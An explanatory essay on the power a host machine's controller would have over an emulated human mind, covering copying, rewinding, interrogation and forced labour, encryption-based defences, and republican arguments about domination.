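# The power of a host over a digital person, and encrypted execution as a defence

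## What is a digital person's host, and what does encrypted execution mean?

A digital person is a mind with a person's moral standing that exists as a running computation. The usual example is an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a human brain from a detailed scan and remembers, reasons and feels as the original did. A mind that engineers wrote from scratch would also count if it had the same standing. Philosophers dispute whether any computation could have that standing, and the questions here arise only if some computation can.

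A digital person's host is whoever controls the machine the person runs on. The host might be a cloud company, a government agency, a relative with a server in the basement or a thief with a stolen file. On an ordinary computer, the host can read everything in memory, and therefore everything in the digital person's mind. Encrypted execution means using mathematics or protected hardware to run a program so that the host cannot read its state.

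Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of physical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, while an emulation would either recall it or find nothing. The difference matters for privacy because a diary model contains roughly what its author wrote down, while an emulation would also contain what the author left out.

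### State, update rule and input

A digital person comes down to a repeated calculation:

S[t+1] = F(S[t], input[t])

S[t] is the state at step t, meaning all the stored information that determines what the mind is at that moment, including passing moods. F is the update rule, the program that computes the next state from the present one. The input is what arrives from outside during the step, such as an image for the eyes or a sentence for the ears. Each step also produces output in the form of speech or movement. The notation is close to that of *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for protecting such minds from whoever runs them.

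A fruit fly makes the formula concrete. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a minimal model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Every neuron in it adds up incoming signals until it reaches a threshold, and then fires. Stripped of some details, such as the delay between one neuron and the next, the rule for neuron i is:

v_i[t+1] = a·v_i[t] + w·Σ_j A_ij·s_j[t] + x_i[t]

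Here v_i is the neuron's voltage, and a is a number below 1 that makes the voltage leak away. A_ij is the number of connections running from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. The term s_j is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 otherwise, x_i is the input from the senses, and w is a single constant that the modellers found by trial and error. A neuron that passes the threshold fires and resets. The state S is the list of voltages and firings, and F contains the wiring and the constants. Because the wiring never changes, this fly cannot learn. For a digital person to learn as people do, the strengths of the connections would have to change with experience, so they would belong to S, along with everything else that makes up a memory.

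The host holds all three parts. S is stored in the host's memory chips, F is code on the host's disks, and every input to the mind passes through the host's machine, as does every output. If the calculation uses random numbers, the host's machine supplies those too, and a host who records them can repeat any stretch of the person's life exactly.

None of this would require exotic equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes, which brings the whole mouse brain to one or two terabytes, about the capacity of a laptop's drive. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. That figure assumes simplified neurons, and the true number could be much larger because nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Even so, the emulation would be a file, and data centres routinely copy large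 files. *Whole brain emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), counts backup copies among the possible benefits of emulation for the individual. But a backup benefits whoever controls it, and if that is the host, the host has another copy of someone else.

Strangers have already run a model of a nervous system as they pleased, in a small and harmless case. In September 2026 scientists released a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's nervous system, and within days people on the internet were posting videos of it playing Doom and Beat Saber and setting it up as a cryptocurrency trader. Mineault recounts that some onlookers were uneasy and that one spoke of torture. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not even run a full loop from sensation to movement. That seems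 right, and it answers the worry about this fly. But the people who ran the demonstrations needed no one's permission for what they did to the model, and a stranger who had a digital person's file could treat that person just as freely.

Nobody has this kind of access to a biological person. A jailer can confine, hurt and question a prisoner but can't reach the contents of the brain inside the skull, and scientific instruments still give only limited access. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording, in any species, that captures more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Recordings of single neurons in people come from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes. Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain, which technicians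 preserve with chemicals, cut into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image.

The human body also limits what a captor can do to a prisoner, and a digital person has these protections only if someone builds them in. A captor has one prisoner in one place, who tires, faints and can die permanently. Growing another human being takes years and produces a different person. Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state, so a prisoner who has resisted an interrogator still remembers the questions and the refusal.

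### The cryptographic tools

Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone who lacks the right key. This key is a secret number, much smaller than the data it protects. Public-key systems use pairs of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check those signatures.

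Ordinary encryption would protect a digital person in storage. A thief who steals an encrypted snapshot (a saved copy of a mind's state, from which someone could run it again) can't read or run it without the key. But when the mind runs, an ordinary processor needs the plaintext of S[t] to compute S[t+1], and a host who controls the processor can read the plaintext at that moment. Encrypted execution is an attempt to prevent this, and there are broadly three tools for it.

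Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Given an encrypted S[t] and an encrypted input, the host can produce an encrypted S[t+1] without learning what any of them contains. The output is also encrypted, so no one can read the person's words until a keyholder, meaning anyone who has the secret key, decrypts them.

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that others can run it but learn as little as possible about how it works. Christiano's proposal relies on a precise form called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under this form, if two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. With suitable design, an obfuscated program can contain a secret key and use it to decrypt data without the host seeing.

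Trusted hardware is a chip or device built so that even its owner cannot read or alter what happens inside it. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and which program it is running. Its users have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way into the chip. The purely mathematical tools depend instead on certain problems staying too hard for anyone to solve.

### How far brain emulation has come

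No human emulation exists, and none is close. The largest brain map by number of neurons, the one behind the September 2026 videos, has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, present it as a step towards modelling the human brain, which they write "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to single connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, some 0.00007 percent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A map is also well short of a working brain because, as Mineault explains, it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the neurons' electrical properties. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons walking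 and grooming in a simulated body, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) it cannot form a memory. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford announced in November 2026 would be a simulation on the definitions above. It is an AI model that its makers plan to train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The main shortage is of experimental data, more than of computers or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which considers emulations of animals with under a million neurons possible within the decade. For a human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests the wait is probably a few decades.

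### Where the question came from

People were asking about the privacy of uploaded minds long before any of these maps existed. On 22 March 1993, Steve Witham, a subscriber to the cypherpunks mailing list, answered another subscriber's questions about what Witham called encrypted computing. *Re: Encrypted computing questions* (Witham, 1993) describes a program that would take in encrypted data and do the equivalent of decrypting and processing it, without ever turning any of it into plaintext, except perhaps the final output. Nobody could work out what the program had done, or recover its key, by studying the code or watching it run. Any state left over at the end would also be encrypted.

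This is a fair description of what encrypted execution would have to achieve, but Witham did not know how to achieve it. Witham guessed that the program must somehow merge with its own private key, and asked what sort of encryption could allow that. Cryptographers had no answer in 1993, and the first fully homomorphic scheme came only in 2009. Witham also asked how the program's maker could convince users that the program never secretly decrypts their data and that the maker has thrown away the key. Better mathematics alone would not solve that problem.

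The March post concerns programs in general. Ten weeks later, on 1 June, Witham wrote about a program that is a person, this time to both the cypherpunks and the extropians, a list for enthusiasts of life extension and mind uploading. Witham's *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?* (1993) first asks whether a process running in a computer can ever verify that it has privacy. It then asks how someone about to be uploaded could provide for "their continuing privacy", whether anything could stop "the bad guys" from copying an upload and torturing information out of the copy, and, if nothing could, whether the upload might still be secure.

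Witham found the question tough even under generous assumptions. Readers could take as given strong public-key encryption, truly tamper-proof computers and operating systems with proven isolation between processes. They could even suppose that humans can memorise things which nobody can decode from a dump of the upload's memory. That last assumption does not settle the question, because the copy still knows the secret, and an attacker who cannot find it in the data can run the copy and force it to talk.

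In Witham's 1993 post, torture is a way to get information. Christiano's proposal, 28 years later, is motivated by the suffering itself, and by the fear that someone could obtain a digital person's code and run great numbers of copies "in horrible conditions". Unlike Witham, Christiano gives a detailed construction. It seals the person and a private virtual home inside an obfuscated program, and adds further protections against unauthorised copying and rewinding (returning a mind to an earlier snapshot and running it again). Christiano expects the method to stay too expensive for most digital people, and hopes that most of them will feel secure for other reasons.

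It is an open question what those reasons could be. Is encryption a digital person's only defence against its host, or could law, ownership of the machine, or something else protect a mind that its host can read?

Witham's association with the cypherpunks raises a further question of how the need for privacy from one's own host differs from the need for privacy from a government. The cypherpunks wanted privacy software for everyone. A draft by Eric Raymond, which a subscriber had posted a week earlier as meyer's *FAQ* (1993), gave the list's aim as tools for communicating in ways that snoopers cannot tap. The snooper they had in mind was often a government intercepting messages between two people. Each of those people had their own head, and usually their own computer, in which to keep a key. A digital person on someone else's machine starts with neither a head nor a computer of its own.

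## What can a host do to an emulation it can read?

On an ordinary machine the host holds an emulation's state S, its update rule F and its input, so whatever the host does to the person comes down to an operation on one of them. The main powers are these:

| Power | What the host does | Must the host understand the mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looks at S[t] in memory | Not to get the numbers, but to turn them into thoughts |
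| Copying | Writes S[t] to a second machine and runs both | No |
| Pausing | Stops applying F and keeps S[t] | No |
| Changing speed | Applies F more or fewer times per second | No |
| Rewinding | Puts an earlier state in place of S[t] and runs on from there | No |
| Editing | Changes numbers in S[t], or changes F | For precise changes, yes; for crude ones, no |
| Controlling sensation | Chooses input[t] | Only the code in which the senses send signals |
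| Deleting | Erases S[t] and any snapshots | No |

### Powers that need no understanding of the mind

Most of these powers require no understanding of how the mind works, since making an emulation doesn't require it either. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared making an emulation, or "upload", to porting software, which means getting an existing program to run on a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how the program works. Similarly, engineers with good models of the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, could port a brain without knowing how the whole produces a thought. The first hosts might therefore know very little about the minds on their machines but still know how to copy the files that contain them.

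A host can pause a person without the person noticing. S[t+1] follows from S[t] in the same way whether the host computes it a microsecond or a century later, so the person can find out only from the outside world, where a court case may have ended or a spouse grown old. A change of speed is just as hard to detect from inside. A host who runs someone at a thousandth of normal speed lets almost three years pass in what feels to that person like a day. A host who runs someone in an empty room at a thousand times normal speed can put them through a year of solitary confinement in under nine hours. A Gizmodo article that quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, lists "time-rate rights", a possible right to live in real time, among the unsettled issues.

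A host can cause pain by sending the emulation the signals that injured nerves would send. Whoever built the emulation must already know how to encode these signals, since an emulation without working senses would be of little use to anyone, and the host need not understand what the brain does with them. Hanson observed that such torture might leave no direct physical evidence. Sending no signals would also do harm, since Hanson expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide. The host can also use the emulation's senses to deceive it with a false date, a forged letter or an actor made to look like a friend, and the person has no other source to check these against.

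As long as a snapshot exists, deletion is less final for a digital person than death is for a biological one. A captive with a snapshot from before a suicide attempt cannot escape by dying, because the host can restart them from it.

### Reading thoughts and changing them

A host who opens the memory of a running emulation finds a huge list of numbers, with nothing to mark the ones that hold a bank password. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) assumes that when emulations arrive, people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise one usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. Hanson does expect some mind-reading. If matching areas of two emulated brains were put into matching patterns of activity, one emulation could read the surface of the other's mind. The reader's own brain would do the decoding, so nobody would need a theory of how the decoding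 works. An interrogator who was also an emulation could presumably use this method on a prisoner.

A host that can undo every mistake can also experiment on an emulation without fully understanding it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes altering the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman thought most such alterations would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and the experimenter could delete the failures and build on the successes. In 1994, Hanson had described a harsher version, in which someone reshapes an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even with torture, and reruns the experiment from identical starting points. Hanson did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary,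 but thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

Copying and rewinding partly make up for a host's ignorance. A host who cannot work out which change would make a person obedient can try ten thousand changes on ten thousand copies. But the host learns only what the tests measure, so an edit that produces obedience in every test may also have damaged the person's memory or judgement without the host noticing.

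### The same powers over ordinary programs

Computer scientists designing mobile agents in the 1990s faced much the same list. A mobile agent is a program that its owner sends to run on someone else's machine, for example to search a company's database or buy a cinema ticket. Some agents can stop in the middle of a task, move to another machine and resume there. Most security research at the time aimed to protect the machine from a hostile agent. In *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán addressed how to protect the agent from a hostile machine, a problem they thought researchers had largely ignored.

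Wilhelm and colleagues wrote that once an agent has left, its owner loses all control over its code and data. The host can reverse-engineer the code, analyse the data or change either at will. It can also experiment on the agent by feeding it arbitrary data, watching how it reacts and resetting it to its initial state. These experiments might reveal secrets that the host cannot find by inspecting the code and data. Their example is a shopping agent that carries the details of several credit cards, of which a seller should see at most one. A host that experiments on the agent might obtain them all, presumably by getting it to pay repeatedly.

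The host could use the same method to find the most an agent would pay for something. Suppose the agent's limit is a whole number of dollars between 0 and 1,023. The host offers it a ticket at $512, resets the agent, and then tries $768 if it accepted or $256 if it refused. Each offer halves the remaining range, so ten are enough to find the limit to the dollar. Once reset, the agent has no record of the offers.

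Wilhelm and colleagues point out that a program on its owner's computer has guarantees so basic that people rarely think of them. Its code runs correctly and at most once, and it has a reasonably reliable clock. These guarantees depend on the owner's physical control of the machine. Without them, someone could duplicate or rewind a digital person, tamper with their thinking, or hide from them how much time has passed.

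Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST with the number SP 800-19, sort a host's attacks on an agent under four headings:

- Masquerade: the host poses as a different, trusted machine to lure the agent in.
- Denial of service: the host ignores the agent's requests, delays it at a critical moment, declines to run it or terminates it without notice. The host can also pile on new work so that the agent never finishes.
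- Eavesdropping: the host monitors every instruction the agent executes and all the data it brings or produces. Even where a message is unreadable, the host can draw conclusions from who receives it. An agent that contacts a travel agency suggests that its owner's house will soon be empty.
- Alteration: the host changes the agent's code, state or data, or its messages, for instance turning "sell" into "buy".

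An author can sign an agent's code so that others can detect changes to it, but Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to its state while it runs. This is a problem for a digital person, whose memories are all in the state. Their guide treats copying and replaying separately, as attacks by someone who intercepts an agent in transit and, for example, submits its purchase order several times. A host can do both without intercepting anything. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018, saying that technology had become far more complex, but added complexity does not by itself remove any of these powers from a machine's owner.

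Neither list includes suffering, because nobody supposes that a shopping agent can suffer. Feeding arbitrary data to a shopping agent costs its owner money, but doing the same to an emulation could be torture.

### Interrogation by rewinding

An attacker can question a digital person much as it can reset an agent to learn its top price. Christiano's proposal *Secure homes for digital people* describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of someone and exposes it to a billion different inputs until one produces the response the attacker wants. Christiano notes that someone may be cagey in almost every situation and still let down their guard in one, and the attacker can go further from there.

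Suppose a prisoner knows a password and gives it away in one conversation out of 1,000, through confusion or misplaced trust. The host takes a snapshot before the first question and starts every conversation from it. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that at least one out of n succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^n

For 1,000 conversations this comes to about 63 percent, and for 5,000 about 99 percent. If each lasts an hour, 5,000 in a row take almost seven months, but a host with enough machines can start 5,000 copies from the snapshot and finish within an hour. A more cautious prisoner, who slips once in 10,000 conversations, only makes the host's task ten times longer.

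The prisoner remembers none of the failed interrogations. Someone who had sat through all 999 would know the interrogator's tricks, and might be hardened or worn out. For this prisoner, every interrogation is the first, so only the interrogator gains experience. The prisoner also cannot know what they have already given away, since they may have said it in a run that the host has since erased.

The numbers are invented, and the attempts may not be independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower than 63 percent. If the host repeats exactly the same inputs and random numbers, the prisoner gives the same answer, so the host has to vary something between runs. A thousand slight variations on one bad argument may all fail for the same reason, which would put the true chance well below 63 percent. But an interrogator who studies each failure and improves the next attempt would have a better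 chance than the formula gives.

The host also has to tell whether an answer is true. It can easily test a password, but the name of an accomplice may be a lie told to end the pain. Comparing answers from multiple runs also helps here, because a true answer should stay the same while an improvised lie would probably change. A cover story the prisoner prepared before the snapshot would pass this check.

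Jansen and Karygiannis noticed that events involving software agents can be hard to roll back, because what an agent did may have depended on other agents whose behaviour nobody can recreate. A host who lets an imprisoned emulation speak to outsiders has the same problem, since the outsiders remember what happened. The problem disappears in a sealed simulation, where the host supplies every input. Cryptographers have proposed technical barriers to rewinding, but an emulation that its host can read has none.

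### Free labour, and what limits it

Economists have written more about work than about any other reason to abuse an emulation. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole one copy of an upload could secretly run millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Uploads might therefore prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

"Lena" (2021), a short story by the pseudonymous writer qntm, imagines the trade in detail through a fictional encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, the man scanned, agreed to the procedure, but the courts rule that he has no say over how others use the result, and copies of him do routine work all over the world. Operators like this scan because it wakes up willing, and it cooperates best if they falsely tell it that little time has passed since the scan. qntm later insisted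 in an essay that "Lena" isn't about uploading, and in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion of that essay, one reader remarks that earlier debate had barely touched on the story's implications for the present. The story proves nothing as a forecast, but it illustrates how a slave-owner could manage with only a file, a lie about the date and a way to restart the emulation.

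Bryan Caplan (2016), also an economist, thinks that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect. Most people would not see them as human, so the law would not protect them, and their makers could choose docile people to copy. Moral and legal barriers aside, Caplan thinks an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is not knowing how much the worker can do. Copying removes that reason, because the employer can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieve, and then threaten every copy with horrible pain for doing less.

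Caplan calls this a great outcome, assuming that emulations would not be conscious. One of his readers, Jan Mikkelsen, objected that the scheme relies on emulations responding to torture, so it is reasonable to think they are conscious. An unconscious copy of a brain might react in the same way, so this doesn't prove that emulations are conscious, but an employer who relies on the threat of pain has little basis for being sure that they don't feel it.

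In a reply on Econlib (2016), Hanson says there is no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, though he denies having claimed that emulations would not be slaves. His *The Future of Slavery* (2016) argues from the economics of past slavery that owners used close control and frequent pain mainly for simple work they could easily watch, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. When a job required judgement or initiative, owners more often gave slaves some discretion, seldom hurt them and let them keep part of what they earned. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs. His account of the history calls for some caution, since the economist Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), calls some of his statements simply wrong and others open to dispute.

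The argument also has support beyond history. In Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a boss who knows only when a ship arrives cannot tell a lazy crew from bad weather, and harsher punishment does not solve this. Workers also notice things about a job that their boss cannot see, and they have to be willing to act on them. Resentful workers can do damage that is hard to trace, and fear makes it harder to think. Caplan's test copies would show what a worker can do in general, but Hanson answers that most of what a boss doesn't know concerns the circumstances of the particular job.

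These restraints limit a host who can copy and rewind a worker less than they limit the captain of a galley. To tell laziness from bad luck, the host can run one worker through the same task many times from a single snapshot, changing only the chance events. To catch sabotage, the host can give the job to several emulations that cannot communicate and compare the results, though copies of one person might all cheat in the same way. The host can also get willing work without frightening anyone. Shulman describes saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it works best, and starting a copy from that moment for each short task, then deleting the copy afterwards. This might increase output severalfold. Shulman assumes the emulations accept deletion for the sake of a group they belong to, and expects self-interested ones to prefer escape. A host who controls every input could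 avoid the problem by not telling them about the deletion. A host who needs willing and competent work therefore has a reason to deceive emulations as well as a reason not to torture them.

Owning an emulation may also bring little profit. Hanson expects competition among copies to push wages down close to the cost of running the hardware, which would remove most of the gain from owning a worker. A comment under *The Future of Slavery* gives a hypothetical example in which an emulation earns 0.1 percent more than it costs to run, so a monitoring system that costs 0.1 percent uses up the whole surplus. Peter McCluskey, replying to Caplan, pointed out that a human owner who checks on very fast emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four of their years. The owner could have other emulations watch them, but would then need to trust the watchers.

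Low wages would protect emulations only once many copies were competing for the same work. The first person to steal a copy, or a thief whose copy has skills nobody sells legally, could make a lot of money. Hanson also concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allows slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy. Everyone else's reluctance would then not limit the supply.

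### Secrets, experiments, extortion and cruelty

A host who wants something other than work has less reason to hold back. Someone who steals a snapshot of a company director has everything the director knew that day, and can question copies until one talks. The director may never find out. Hanson lists exposed secrets, lost investments, torture and slavery among the reasons most emulations would fear the theft of their minds.

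Emulations would be useful to experimenters, who could give identical subjects different treatments. Shulman imagines educating thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Staged situations could test the copies' loyalty in the same way. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* treats it as an open question whether an emulation may morally volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments, knowing that a backup will replace the copy that suffers. A host that can read an emulation's file can run such experiments without its consent.

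A kidnapper could threaten to hurt a copy of a person and demand money from the original, who may share the copy's past, or from the family. Releasing a biological hostage ends the threat, but a kidnapper who hands over a copy's file can keep another and demand money again. The family has no way to check that every copy is gone.

A host may want only to make an emulation suffer. In the comments on Caplan's post, Mikkelsen imagines a religious group that acquires a copy of someone it considers a sinner and tortures the copy endlessly, to make sure that the sinner goes to hell. Such a host wants no work or information, so the emulation can't frustrate it with sabotage or false answers. The remaining restraint is the cost of computing. If that cost is roughly proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, a century of torment for the emulation costs about the same whether it is run over a hundred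 years or a month. Many people could afford this if hardware were cheap enough for emulations to live on tiny wages. Most of them would presumably never want to do it, but the safety of any emulation they hosted would depend on that.

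## Why does a host's power matter if the host never abuses it?

Suppose that Ruth, an emulation, runs on her old friend Daniel's server. He has promised never to read her mind, change it or copy it, and he has kept his word for forty years. He could have broken it on any day, and she would probably never have known. Ruth has been lucky to have him as her host, but one tradition in political philosophy holds that she has not been free.

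### The slave with a kind master

Republicanism is a tradition that takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, not from any modern party. Its standard example is a slave with a good-natured master. The law allows the master to whip the slave on a whim, but he mostly leaves the slave alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that the slave would also be freer than a cruel master's slaves, and would become freer still by learning to read the master's moods and stay on his good side. Those consequences are harder to accept, and republicans conclude that freedom means having no master at all. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that he hated slavery, not "its mere incidents".

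The philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to develop this idea. Pettit called it "anti-power" in 1996 and freedom as non-domination in 1997. The version in Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, comes down to four steps:

1. Someone interferes with your choice if they remove one of your options, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these.
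2. Someone dominates your choice if they can interfere with it at will, or more or less at will, even if they never do.
3. Someone dominates you as a person if the choices they can interfere with in this way include your basic liberties. These are the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, communicating with others, moving house and making contracts.
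4. You are less free to the extent that someone dominates you.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to. The worker can speak only because the employer allows it.

Daniel can interfere with Ruth in all the ways on the list. If she tries to write to a lawyer, he can remove the option by blocking the message, replace it with a worse one by pausing her for a month each time she writes, or forge the lawyer's reply. He can also leave her options alone and edit her wishes so that she no longer wants a lawyer, which the definition does not clearly cover. Pettit counts manipulating someone's understanding of an option as interference, but Ruth might understand this option perfectly well and just not want it. It would be odd to count the forged reply as interference but not the edit, which takes more away from her.

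On an ordinary machine, Daniel can do these things at will because nobody else has to find out. Pettit does not ask for complete protection, and allows that social norms or the fear of being shunned may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their power over others. But norms restrain people only when somebody might find out what they do, and even Ruth could lose a week and have no memory of it. Even a law against tampering would leave Daniel's power much as it was if nobody could detect the tampering.

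Ruth's basic liberties all depend on Daniel's server. She uses it to speak to other people and manage her money. She can move only if Daniel sends her file to another host and deletes his own copy, so she cannot even try to run away, as a slave could.

Pettit's test of adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether there is good reason for fear, even if nobody feels it. This matters for emulations because a host could edit out their fear. Ruth would then look Daniel in the eye calmly, though she would have as much reason to be afraid as before.

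Pettit holds that people dominate others only if they know they have the power to interfere, and this condition fits hosts badly. A cloud company might have no idea that one of the thousands of programs on its servers is a person. The company then seems not to dominate that person, even though an employee could kill the person by deleting old files. So an emulation needs more from a host than non-domination.

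### Creating someone who will be at your mercy

Daniel did not make Ruth, but many hosts would make the minds they run. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is permissible to create a person who will be so exposed to other people's decisions. The paper uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability: B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something B needs to flourish, only A can provide it, and A can choose to withhold it.

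Chomanski treats this vulnerability as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable to A if more people can independently supply what B needs, if B needs it less, or if A has less discretion. An emulation on an ordinary machine is vulnerable in all three respects, because it needs the next step of its own computation, only the host can supply that step, and the host can stop whenever it likes.

Part of the case comes from Anders Sandberg's 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulation, which Chomanski quotes. Sandberg points out that an emulation's body is not self-contained, and that the emulation may have no control over the hardware it needs to survive. He proposes strict privacy, together with legal protection for emulations or ownership of the hardware they run on, since this is "in a sense their physical bodies". Biological people own themselves at least in the sense that nobody else owns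 their brains. Daniel owns the hardware Ruth runs on, which is the nearest thing she has to a brain, and he could sell it. Transferring ownership to her would be an improvement, but whoever had the key to the server room would still have most of a host's powers.

To find out when creating such a person is wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child's body will contain an indestructible device with which one man, Balthasar, can change the child's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill the child instantly. Balthasar must decide whether to accept. Chomanski thinks accepting is clearly permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, and clearly wrong if everyone is selfish and many enjoy cruelty. The real world is somewhere in between,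 so whether creating such a person is wrong depends on what we can expect people to do with the power.

Chomanski therefore looks for conditions that would bring the real world closer to the just one. Someone should vet those who want to create emulations, monitor them afterwards and punish those who abuse their position. But regulators are no better than anyone else, so if we can't trust makers to put an emulation's interests before their own, we can't simply trust regulators to do so either. Protecting emulations has to be in the protectors' own interest, and Chomanski thinks emulations should be able to leave protectors who fail them.

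Good intentions can also lead to abuse. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, a fictional emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her maker is technically a non-profit, and its staff sincerely hope to end wage labour and lengthen human lives. Because they also have to make sure Emma is safe, they monitor her thoughts without telling her, let her believe she has escaped to see what she does, and erase her memory and adjust her mind when she chooses badly. When she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate minds like hers, they delete the belief. Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in her treatment, including surveillance, deception, brainwashing, confinement and unpaid work. They don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all this, but nobody in the story needs to be cruel for it to happen,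 and Emma's makers could honestly believe they were decent hosts.

### Patients, infants and passengers

Many people depend on the goodwill of others without being anything like slaves. A patient under anaesthetic cannot resist the surgeon, and airline passengers depend on the pilot. Chomanski replies that passengers choose to fly (an emulation does not choose to be created), and that most such dependence is slighter and much shorter than an emulation's, which could last for its whole existence.

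This reply doesn't cover an unconscious patient brought in by ambulance, who has chosen nothing. In Pettit's example of life-savers on a beach, a drowning swimmer depends on them completely. But the life-savers would dominate the people on the beach if, for instance, they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Needing someone's help is therefore different from being subject to their unchecked power. The surgeon works in front of colleagues and may have to answer to a court, and the pilot is on the same plane as the passengers. Daniel works alone and is in no physical danger if Ruth comes to harm.

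Infants are a closer parallel, as Chomanski accepts. Philosophers disagree about whether extreme vulnerability is good for children, but Chomanski thinks it would be bad for an adult to remain that vulnerable indefinitely. An emulation could have an adult's mind from its first day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights, for example, reduced parents' arbitrary power and improved family life.

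The same article concedes that it may be impossible to remove the rest of that power without destroying the family. Some of a host's power may likewise be impossible to remove, since somebody has to keep the machine running. These replies leave open how much of that power an emulation should tolerate if the alternative is not to exist.

### Whether unused power does any harm

A sceptic might say that only actual harm matters. Daniel has not harmed Ruth, and if he is reliably kind he never will, so she has nothing to complain about. On this view, people value freedom because it makes interference unlikely, and a kind master does that just as well as a law.

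The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a related objection, which Pettit tries to answer in a 2026 paper. Kolodny argues that republicans object to what happens in merely possible worlds. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, he says, then everyone is always dominated, because any group of people could in principle band together against them.

Pettit replies by distinguishing somebody who already has the power to interfere with you from somebody who might come to have it. Daniel has the password to Ruth's server now, while a burglar who might steal the server next year has no power over her yet. Ruth should worry about the burglar in proportion to how likely the theft is, and about Daniel in proportion to how likely he is to interfere. But she also has a reason to worry about Daniel however unlikely he is to interfere, because she is already in his power.

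Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority, one person ranking beneath another. But on that account only individual people can rank above one another, so a company cannot be anyone's superior. Pettit also infers that a stronger party could end the inferiority by refusing to use or endorse its power. An emulation hosted by a company, or by someone as modest as Daniel, might then have no complaint. On Pettit's account both emulations have a complaint, which seems the better result, since either host could delete its emulation at any time.

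A sceptic can still ask what the extra reason amounts to when there is no chance of abuse. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* tries to answer critics such as Gerald Gaus, who say that republicans end up treating barely felt constraints as unfreedom. Chomanski's perfectly just world also supports the sceptic, since nobody there needs to vet or monitor Balthasar. Giving the child a life may be permissible even if the child is unfree, because freedom is one good among several. But republicans would presumably still want the device gone, and Chomanski's argument gives them no reason to insist on its removal. I know of no argument that would persuade someone who sees nothing wrong in a power that is certain never to be used.

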